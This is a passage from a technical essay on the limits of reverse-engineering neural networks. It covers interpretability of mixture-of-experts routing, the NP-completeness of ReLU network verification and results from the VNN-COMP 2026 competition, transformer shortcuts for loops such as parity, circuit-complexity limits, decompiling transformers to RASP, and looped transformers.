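The comparison by Herbst and colleagues favors the experts in two respects. For each concept, they reported the best layer of an ordinary model but the best single expert in any layer of a mixture model, so the mixture models had far more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

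It is more doubtful that a whole expert has one describable job. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, and a second model use the description to predict which texts had activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another promotes words typical of patents.

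*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the method with a stricter test. Herbst and colleagues had used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. *RouterInterp* used 15% positives, which lowers that score to 0.26. On this test, the one-sentence descriptions averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. A list of the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert did slightly better on OLMoE, at 0.34.

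Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts handle several unrelated topics. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single topic would have had all 20 in one group, and random features would have fallen into about 17 groups. The average was about 11 in both models. One expert responded to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and also to herbs and spices. Such combinations may be efficient, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. When Lasy and colleagues based their descriptions on many separate features, the scores improved clearly, to 0.49 and 0.60, but each description became a long list of cases instead of a short label.

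Experts don't specialize neatly by subject either. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed routing on exam questions from nine fields and found that the same two to five experts in a layer received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in every field. Disabling these experts in a middle layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the model's accuracy from 39% to 9%. The researchers didn't compare this with disabling other experts, so the drop doesn't show that these experts matter more than others. They also generally measured routing at the last token of each question, where questions in the same format may give the router similar inputs.

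*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) suggests why researchers keep reaching different conclusions. It ranks individual neurons by how much they contribute on texts from a given field. The top 6.25% overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same field, but by only 15–24% between fields. So neurons do specialize, but those for one field are spread over experts that also serve other fields. Experts with a disproportionate number of a field's neurons do receive more of its tokens. Researchers can therefore find both experts that receive more tokens from a particular field and experts that serve several fields, depending on which they look for.

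Ye and colleagues propose studying the sequence of experts a token passes through instead of single experts. They followed the top-scoring expert in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b and found that tokens with identical sequences tended to have related meanings, even in different languages. The English word "overseas" shared a sequence with two Chinese words for the same idea. But nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion such sequences, so being able to interpret them doesn't reduce the model's behavior to a short list of cases.

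These findings are consistent with an observation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026). The scores are a linear function of the token's state, so tokens with similar states get similar experts, and routing patterns follow from how the model arranges its states. They conclude that explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining the states. It may be harder, because tokens with different states can also get the same experts. In later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them, and the patterns separated only once it began to answer.

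Designers can also try to make experts interpretable from the start. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model in which few neurons are active within each expert and the router gives priority to experts with the fewest active neurons. The paper reports that MoE-X is much easier to interpret than ordinary models and predicts text better than GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this comparison gives little evidence of how much the approach would worsen text prediction in a model of current size.

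### What made recovery possible

DeMovfuscator could rebuild a program's hidden control-flow graph in seconds because the program used a discrete flag and a small set of known operations, and was derived from an original that had branches. Trained networks have some of these properties, and mixture-of-experts models have more of them than other networks do.

The `on` flag takes only two values, and every block reads it. Kirsch and colleagues consider this the main weakness of linearization and recommend strengthening the technique by hiding the flag and the state variable better. A network with GELU neurons has no such flag, because it has millions of gates and most are partly open. A router does make discrete choices, and its location is known. Ye and colleagues use this to split each token's state exactly into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. In gpt-oss-20b,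 the first part has at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions for any given router.

The lookup tables were recognizable because the M/o/Vfuscator's arithmetic uses a short list of operations, and two test inputs were enough to tell the operations apart. A transformer's basic operations are just as well known, since its code specifies every matrix multiplication and softmax. But nobody has a catalog of the higher-level computations that trained weights typically perform, so an analyst has no list to check a group of neurons against.

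This limits what an analyst learns from recovering a condition. When DeMovfuscator solves for a label, it gets a single number that identifies a block. The condition for a router in gpt-oss-20b to choose a particular set of four experts is equally exact. Each of the four scores must exceed each of the other 28, which makes 112 linear inequalities. But their variables are the 2,880 numbers of the token's state, and an analyst who doesn't know what those numbers represent can't interpret the condition.

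Finally, every program that DeMovfuscator handled began as source code with branches, so there was a definite graph to recover. Where the source was available, Kirsch and colleagues could compare their result with it. A trained network has no original source code to compare against. Several different programs might describe its behavior about equally well, and the only way to choose among them is to test how well each predicts what the network does.

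## How activation functions multiply the cases to check

An analyst who wants to cover many inputs at once has to consider both cases of a ReLU, even though it isn't a branch. A symbolic execution engine explores both sides of a branch in much the same way. In effect, every ReLU is a merged formula like "2y if x < 5, else 3y", and the solver has to choose between the cases.

A network's activation pattern on a given input is which of its ReLUs are on. In a network of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, fixing the pattern leaves only linear steps, so the whole network is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix and adding a constant. Each run has one pattern, but n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns, each with its own linear function. If the neurons in GPT-3's MLP layers were ReLUs, each token would pass through 4.7 million of them.

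### A million pieces from forty units

A small example shows how quickly the cases can multiply. Take the function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. Up to x = 1/2 the second ReLU is off, so T(x) = 2x, which rises from 0 to 1. Beyond that point both are on, so T(x) = 2 − 2x, which falls back to 0. The graph looks like a tent, and mathematicians call T the tent map.

Now feed the output into a second copy of T. While x goes from 0 to 1/2, the second copy receives every number from 0 to 1 and draws a complete tent. While x goes from 1/2 to 1, it receives the same numbers in reverse and draws another. Each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces:

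| Copies of T | ReLUs | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

Depth is essential here. Forty ReLUs in one layer could produce at most 41 pieces, because each bends the graph at one point. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) cites a limit of about m^d regions, and never more than 2^m, for a layer of m units with d inputs.

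Ordinary networks have far fewer activation patterns than the maximum for their depth. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that a randomly initialized network has on average at most about as many patterns as its number of units raised to the power of its number of inputs. Depth affects this limit only by adding units. In their experiments, training didn't raise the count far above that level, even when the task was to memorize random data. A typical network with one input and 40 ReLUs would have tens of pieces instead of a million.

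This makes a large difference when there are few inputs. With 300 units and five inputs, the estimate is about 300^5, or 2.4 trillion patterns, compared with 2^300, a number with 91 digits. The estimate doesn't help when there are many inputs. With 1,750 units and the 784 pixels of a small image, it is about 1,750^784, which is far larger than 2^1,750.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The usual formal version takes a network N, a region P of inputs and a region Q of outputs, both described by linear inequalities, and asks:

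Is there an x in P such that N(x) is in Q?

Q normally contains the outputs that should never occur. A "yes" answer then comes with a counterexample, an input in P whose output is in Q, and a "no" answer proves that the network is safe on all of P.

For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for all cases would mean that P = NP.

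Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use the activation pattern, a guess of which ReLUs are on, as the certificate. They point out that the more obvious certificate, the input x, consists of real numbers, and nobody had shown that a reasonable number of digits would always be enough. For a unit with input z and output y, the guess "on" becomes the conditions z ≥ 0 and y = z, and the guess "off" becomes z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Together with P and Q, these conditions form a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve in polynomial time.

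Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a single tent map T(x) can reach 3/4. Guessing that the first unit is on and the second is off gives the constraints x ≤ 1/2 and 2x ≥ 3/4, which x = 3/8 satisfies. If a guess is wrong, its linear program has no solution, and the analyst has to try another pattern. All the difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. With at most ten, the analyst needs to solve no more than 1,024 linear programs, however large the rest of the network is.

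The other half of the proof turns a known hard problem into a network. The problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + (1 − B) + C)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the clauses gives the full number exactly when all of them hold. The network also has to reject inputs such as 0.4, which are neither true nor false.

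Katz and colleagues published this construction in 2017, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, one of the first practical verifiers for ReLU networks. Their test for inputs near 0 or 1 had a flaw, as Sälzer and Lange showed, because it accepted every number in between. The repaired test is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later made a similar repair in an extended version.

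The problem stays hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and Bournez and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard with layers only four units wide. A simple input region doesn't make the problem easy either. Froese and colleagues proved that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any fixed input region that has some volume.

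### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

A verifier doesn't go through the patterns one by one. Most of the leading tools combine the following steps:

1. Search for a counterexample directly, by starting at points in P and moving in whatever direction brings the output closer to Q. If this succeeds, the question is settled.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the input of every ReLU, valid for all of P.
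3. Treat each ReLU whose bounds are both positive or both negative as linear, since its case is now known.
4. Enclose each remaining ReLU between two straight lines and use them to bound the output. If the bounds exclude Q, the property is proved.
5. Otherwise pick an undecided ReLU, split the problem into "on" and "off", and repeat from step 2 with the extra condition.

This procedure is called branch and bound. In the worst case it still splits on every unit. In practice, one condition early in the network often settles many later units, and a good bound can eliminate a subproblem with billions of patterns. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the region P instead of the units.

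How well this works depends on the bounds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a separate range for each unit. For the tent map, it gives a range of 0 to 2 for both 2·ReLU(x) and 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), and therefore a range of −2 to 2 for their difference. The true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The error roughly doubles with every copy, and after 20 copies the computed range runs from −2,097,150 to 1,048,576.

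More precise methods keep track of such relationships. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, explain how one of them, DeepPoly, bounds each unit by linear expressions in other units instead of by fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x − 1/2) lies above the line (x − 1/2)/2 and below the line x/2. Substituting these into the formula for T gives

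2x − 2x ≤ T(x) ≤ 2x − (2x − 1),

so T(x) lies between 0 and 1, which is exactly right. The same step works for each of the other 19 copies. A verifier can thus prove that the output never exceeds 1 without splitting on a single ReLU, although the function has over a million pieces. Counting patterns gives an upper limit on the work, but it can be a very poor guide to how hard a particular question is.

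However, the lower line needs the right slope. Slopes of 0 and 1 are also valid, but they would put the upper limit at 2. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that training uses.

Difficulty also depends on how a network is written, and not only on what it computes. A ReLU whose input z is always positive is settled, and its output is simply z. But z also equals

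c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

for any constant c. If z can fall on either side of c, the rewritten network has two undecided units where the original had none. A tool called Relusplitter produces equivalent networks that are harder to verify by turning settled units into undecided ones. It supplied a set of test problems for the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

### What current tools can prove

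Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. A tool solves a problem if it proves the given property or finds a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write over two months, came second with 3,108.

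| Networks | Size | Question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLUs | does the advice meet a safety requirement? | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | up to 700 ReLUs | does the formula have a solution? | 100 of 100 |
| sentence classifiers | 128 ReLUs | does rewording leave the class unchanged? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | do small pixel changes leave the class unchanged? | 18 of 18 |
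| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | same | 160 of 200 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | same | 123 of 200 |

Tools have become much faster at solving the ACAS Xu problems, which date from the Reluplex paper. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all the problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them.

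The number of parameters is a bad predictor of difficulty. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN proved every property for VGG-16 and left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. Difficulty depends more on how many units a change to the input leaves undecided and how tightly a tool can enclose the nonlinear steps.

The percentages depend on which problems the organizers include. The vision transformer set leaves out images that a basic method could easily verify, so it contains mostly hard cases. One tool, ACT, claimed to have verified all 200. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so a program that always answered "safe" would have matched ACT's score on this set. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Verifiers can have bugs, and the organizers recorded at least one incorrect result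 or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner.

A common objection to the complexity argument is that NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and training doesn't aim to produce worst cases. The results give this objection some support. Four tools solved all 100 problems in the 3-SAT set, which follows the same construction used to prove that verification is NP-hard. A network with 700 ReLUs allows 2^700 activation patterns, but the tools could evidently solve random formulas of this size. So the theorem can't explain why any particular trained network is hard to analyze.

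The objection doesn't remove the difficulty, though. Kaulen, one of the organizers, tested six image classifiers he had trained to be provably robust. He gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and it ran out of time on 5% of them. Widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% in one setting and from 2.4% to 4.0% in another, but made no difference in a third. Training the networks to be provably robust also made them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ones trained to withstand the larger pixel changes classified only about 57% of unaltered images correctly.

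In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems from this collection, 18 of which Kaulen had picked because they had already timed out. No theorem predicts where such cases will occur. The experiments show only that they occur in trained networks, even ones far smaller than language models.

### Smooth activations and softmax

Most language models use GELU or a similar smooth function instead of ReLU, so they have no activation patterns in the strict sense, but they are no easier to verify. Splitting a ReLU into "on" and "off" leaves two exactly linear cases. A verifier can also split the range of a GELU unit's input, but the function is still curved on each part, so the straight lines that bound it get closer without ever becoming exact. The verifier can prove properties that hold with some margin, but it may keep splitting indefinitely when a property only just holds.

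The proof that the problem is in NP also fails for GELU networks, because no guess turns one into a linear program. Isac, Zohar, Barrett and Katz proved in 2023 that for some smooth functions, including the sigmoid, the question of whether any general verification procedure exists is equivalent to a question about arithmetic with exponentials. Alfred Tarski had posed that question decades earlier, and it was then still open. As with transformer encoders, fixed-width arithmetic avoids this particular problem.

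Attention complicates the analysis further because the score q · k multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, and the softmax makes every weight depend on every score. Suppose a verifier has worked out that three attention weights lie between 0.45 and 0.70, between 0.20 and 0.50, and between 0.15 and 0.30. The weights sum to 1, so the second can be at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.40, and the first position always gets the most attention. The ranges alone would allow the second weight to exceed the first. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraint on the sum into its bounds and keeps the products q · k exact where it can.

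Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one test, they examined two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had identified as attending to repeated words. On 60 prompts, one head showed the expected pattern every time and the other 36 times. They then allowed every number in the token vectors to vary by up to 0.0005. They could prove that the first head's pattern survived on all 60 prompts, but could prove this for the second head on only one prompt. Tracing single runs would not have shown how differently the two heads respond to such changes.

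Proving something about the model's output was harder. For 50 eight-token inputs, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the predicted next token would stay the same if the numbers varied by up to 0.002. They certified 45 predictions when comparing the predicted token with only the 20 most likely tokens, but just 20 predictions when comparing it with the full vocabulary. These certificates aren't strict proofs, because they rely on an error estimate that the researchers took from sampled inputs and doubled for safety. With a GPT-2 model about three times as large, checking attention in the second layer alone took about 45 minutes per input.

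Computing capacity is part of the obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify the memory of a single graphics processor as the practical limit, since standard tools keep all their matrices there. They spread verification over several processors, using techniques adapted from the training of large models. Singh and colleagues avoid repeated work by determining once per architecture which matrix entries can be nonzero. Their program, Scepter, completes a DeepPoly analysis of a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons, whereas the other implementations they tested handled at most 968,000. The bounds that a completed analysis produces may still be too loose to prove anything.

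More capacity won't solve the problem of deciding what to prove. Zhang and colleagues allowed variations of typically only 3–7% of the distance from a token to its nearest alternative, so their certificates don't cover changing even one word. The sentence classifiers in the competition come closer to ordinary language, because each region P is a box around the vectors for several rewordings of a sentence. However, a separate language model produces those vectors, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes them as input. The tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but these are points in the box and may not correspond to real sentences.

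GPT-3 has over two million times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the competition. Proving that no text makes GPT-3 output a certain password would require a P that contains every text the model can read. None of these tools has handled a region anything like that for a language model.

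## Doing a loop's work in a fixed number of layers

A program can process a thousand symbols with a short loop that runs a thousand times. A forward pass can't do this, because each layer runs only once and a text may have far more tokens than the network has layers. But each layer works on all positions at the same time, so a network can often replace many sequential steps with a few parallel ones. The output is the same, but the intermediate values may be very different from those in the loop.

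### The parity of 1,024 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A programmer would normally compute it with a loop. A variable s starts at 0, and for each bit x the loop replaces s with s XOR x, which is 1 if s and x differ and 0 if they match. For a string of 1,024 bits, s equals the parity after 1,024 steps.

A tree does the same work in ten layers. The first layer computes the XOR of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves 512 bits. The second layer pairs those up and leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The tree uses 1,023 XORs, about as many as the loop, but each layer computes its XORs in parallel. Each XOR takes a single ReLU, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

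A transformer can also do it in one layer, by counting. If an attention head gives every position the same score, each position gets a weight of 1/1,024. The head then outputs c/1,024, where c is the number of ones. The MLP scales this up to c and applies a sawtooth function:

ReLU(c) − 2·ReLU(c − 1) + 2·ReLU(c − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(c − 1,023).

The graph rises to 1 at c = 1, falls back to 0 at c = 2 and keeps alternating, so the result is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones.

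| Method | Steps in sequence | Intermediate values | If the string gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 1,024 | parity of the bits so far | the same code still works |
| tree | 10 layers | parities of separate blocks | each doubling needs one more layer |
| count and sawtooth | 1 layer | number of ones | each extra bit needs one more ReLU |

Extra layers can also reduce the width the sawtooth needs. Applying ten tent maps in sequence to c/1,024 gives the parity with 20 ReLUs instead of 1,024.

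All these methods give the same answer on each of the 2^1,024 possible strings, so an analyst can't tell them apart by testing inputs and outputs. They differ in the variables they use. An analyst who expected the programmer's loop would look for a bit that flips at every 1, but the counting network computes its answer from the total number of 1s, which the loop never stores.

### Shortcuts for other loops

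The parity loop is a finite automaton with two states. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, asked which other automata a shallow transformer can imitate. They call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input's length. They also require the width to stay reasonable, because otherwise a network could store the answer for every possible string.

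The tree works for every automaton. The automaton's state halfway through the input isn't known until the first half has been processed, so the network works out what each stretch of input does to every possible state. Suppose an automaton has the states A, B and C, and two symbols. "Next" moves it from A to B, B to C or C to A, and "reset" sends it to A from any state. The stretch "next, next" then has the table A→C, B→A, C→B, and "reset, next" has the table A→B, B→B, C→B. Each table has three entries however long the stretch is, and the network can merge the tables of two neighboring stretches into one. Merging in pairs takes about 7 rounds for 100 symbols and 11 for 2,048.

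Liu and colleagues proved that, for many automata, a fixed number of transformer layers can simulate the automaton on inputs of any length. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that these automata can be built from counters that wrap around, as in parity, and memory cells that symbols can overwrite. A single layer can imitate either part, using evenly spread attention to count or sharply focused attention to find the most recent overwrite. The number of layers depends on how many states the automaton has, and the width may have to grow with the input length. The construction fails for automata that involve certain complicated groups of permutations, such as the 120 possible orders of five objects.

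Transformers also learn shortcuts in training. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata on random strings of 100 symbols. On new strings, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right for every automaton, including those whose states are orderings of five objects. The networks can't have memorized the answers, since they were trained on at most a million of at least 2^100 possible strings. But training was unstable, and many runs did much worse.

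It's less clear which shortcuts the networks learned. One automaton tracks a marker that moves left and right along a row of cells with a wall at each end. In a network trained on it, the researchers found attention heads that located the last time the marker hit a wall, much as in a construction they had designed by hand. They managed to interpret only a few simple models, and they don't claim that the other networks match their constructions.

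The parity networks' errors suggest that they count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues had trained them on strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the share of ones changed, accuracy fell, and the errors were concentrated on strings with unusual numbers of ones. A random string of 100 bits has 80 or more ones about once in 1.8 billion tries, so training would not have taught the network the right answer for 80. Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no such errors, because it only has to learn what to do with the next bit.

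### Storing the same knowledge twice

A program that needs to look something up at two stages can call the same subroutine both times. A transformer applies each layer's parameters to every token, but it can't return to an earlier layer during a forward pass. If layer 20 produces a name and the fact about that name is stored in layer 5, the rest of the pass can't use the fact unless a layer after 20 also stores it.

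In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model has to look up two facts in a row. To complete the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such queries and removed those that a model could answer from only part of the text. They tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families, dating from 2023 and 2024.

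To find where in the network each name appears, they copied the vector at a token position into a different prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents. For questions a model answered correctly, they could recover the intermediate name (here Lennon) from the last token of the song title in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. The intermediate name usually appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the query. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the intermediate name appeared at about layer 8 on average and the final answer at about layer 17.

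Sometimes a model answered both halves of a query correctly when asked separately but got the combined query wrong. Biran and colleagues suspected that the intermediate name had appeared too late, at layers that no longer contained the second fact. They tested this by "back-patching", which means recording the vector at a late layer, inserting it at the same position in an earlier layer, and letting the pass continue from there. For 32–66% of the failed queries, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

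This figure is an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because a model with 32 layers offers 496 such choices and success with any one of them counted. Back-patching also gives the network extra layers of computation, so a success doesn't prove that a missing copy of the fact was the problem. But the result fits that explanation well, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a transformer has one central store of facts that it can read at any time.

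Magin anticipated this difficulty in his reply to Nanda's notes. Compilers can inline a subroutine, which means pasting its code into every place that calls it, but they usually leave larger ones separate to save space, so a reverse engineer has to identify each of those only once. Magin expected that people reverse engineering neural networks would probably not have this advantage. Networks may be even harder to analyze than inlined code, because a compiler pastes in the same instructions each time, whereas training adjusts each layer separately. Two layers that store the same fact may therefore store it in different forms, so an analyst who has found one copy can't simply search for the same pattern elsewhere.

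### What a single pass can't compute

Computer scientists describe the limit of shortcuts in terms of circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can have any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in this class. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that this result requires the text length to be polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of bits per number to grow no faster than the logarithm of that size.

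The condition on precision matters for parity because logarithmic precision is just enough to hold a count. *LED* (2026) explains that if the precision stays constant as the text gets longer, the transformer falls into the smaller class AC0, which has no majority gates. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes that parity is provably outside AC0. In the counting network, for example, a head that rounds its average to eight bits gets the same value for 512 ones out of 1,024 as for 513.

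TC0 is only an upper limit, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that fixed-precision transformers can't solve everything in it. The theorem rules out solving a problem outside TC0 in one pass at every input length, but it is hard to prove that a particular problem is outside. A standard candidate is working out the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps. David Barrington showed in 1986 that this is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates. So if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track the cups for arbitrarily many swaps.

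Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. The assumption that they do is worth checking, because AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, not always in the expected direction. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. That hypothesis concerns the total time needed to solve 3-SAT, so its failure does not show whether constant-depth circuits can do what logarithmic-depth circuits do.

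A month later, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't separate the ordinary classes either, because circuits restricted to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than logic circuits. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, he writes that P versus NP is still open and that nobody has a good approach to it. The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ therefore still seems to stand, but such assumptions can fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did.

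Even if the assumption is true, it has little effect on the cups at practical lengths. The tree of tables needs about 20 rounds for a million swaps, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. The transformers that Liu and colleagues trained did well on such problems with at most 16 layers because their strings had only 100 symbols. The limit is more serious for computations that nobody knows how to arrange as a shallow tree, such as running an arbitrary program for thousands of steps. (A sufficiently long chain of thought lifts the limit, as *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) notes, to every problem solvable in polynomial time.)

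The fixed number of layers makes analysis easier in one way, because it limits how many dependent steps a single pass can perform in sequence. Each step can still include a very large number of operations in parallel.

### Programs recovered from trained transformers

Parallel solutions like the one for parity can be hard to read, but how hard depends partly on the language used to express them. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out. A program can select positions, aggregate values from them, and apply a function at each position separately. Counting the ones in a string takes many steps in an ordinary loop but only one aggregation in RASP.

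*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting such programs from trained networks. It first translates the whole network into a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact under a simplifying assumption about layer normalization, but it is enormous because every path through the network gets its own variable. The program starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. In each layer, every attention head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the MLP adds one more. A network with the shape of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 49 trillion variables.

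The method therefore prunes the program in stages while building it. It removes a part if the network's output stays nearly the same without it, and it tries to replace learned matrices with simple rules such as "select positions where the key equals the query". Huang and colleagues count the resulting program as faithful if it matches the network's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

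They tried this on small GPT-2-style models trained on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages. Many of the models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training contained short, readable programs. One found the most common symbol with a histogram, another copied text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, and another checked brackets by counting them. These programs are direct evidence that training doesn't always produce a tangled computation.

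The method failed on models that did not generalize to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that those models rely on more entangled mechanisms, although a failure could also mean that the method's library of simple rules lacked the right one. The pattern fits an existing conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks with short RASP programs. The method's successes were also limited to small networks and tasks with exact answers, and no comparable program exists for a large language model. Even in the successful cases, a program that agrees with its network on 90% of inputs can still fail to describe how the network handles the rest.

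### Putting the loop back

A designer can also restore the loop by running the same layers repeatedly. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, describe the basic design as

h_{r+1} = F(h_r), for r = 0, …, R − 1,

where h is the set of vectors at all positions and F is a block of layers whose parameters stay the same in every round. If R is fixed in advance, an analyst can unroll the loop as before, and the pass is still straight-line code. Some models instead decide during the pass when to stop. That is real control flow, since a computed value determines whether the block runs again.

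*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that turns programs with loops into transformer weights. In its parity program, every position stores its own bit and a marker for whether it is finished, and only the leftmost position starts out finished. In each round, a position whose left neighbor has just finished XORs the neighbor's bit into its own and marks itself finished. The program stops when every position is finished, which takes 1,023 rounds for 1,024 bits. This is the same algorithm as the programmer's loop, with the running parity stored in a known place, but it takes about a hundred times as many rounds as the tree.

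Looping also changes what trained models are good at. Le and colleagues cite an experiment that compared a model with 24 separate layers to one that ran a 12-layer block twice, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the other model, but was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). One possible reason is that the looped model, with about half as many layer parameters, had less room to store facts but could use each fact at two stages.

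*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four trained looped models on 256 grade-school math problems. In three of them, the vectors quickly approached a fixed point, where another round changes almost nothing. Each layer in the repeated block has its own fixed point, so the state moves through the same cycle in every round, and the attention patterns hardly change either. This makes it harder to read the rounds as successive steps of an algorithm. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this convergence to save computation, since rounds near a fixed point add little.

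Within each round, most of the models went through roughly the same stages as an ordinary transformer does over its whole depth, such as mixing information between positions early and refining the prediction later. The exception was Huginn, which normalizes its vectors after every layer. Its mixing stages didn't resemble those of any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

For models that settle, the loop makes analysis easier in some ways, because there are fewer layers to understand and the fixed point is an invariant of the kind that engines look for in ordinary loops. Feeding the original input back into the block in every round seems to help models settle. In tests on randomly initialized networks, Blayney and colleagues found no stable configuration without it. The fourth model, Ouro, doesn't feed the input back in, and it kept drifting for all 128 rounds they ran. Its attention patterns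 looked similar over the first eight rounds but diverged later, so an explanation based on those early rounds would not have held for the rest of the loop.

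## Superposition: more variables than dimensions

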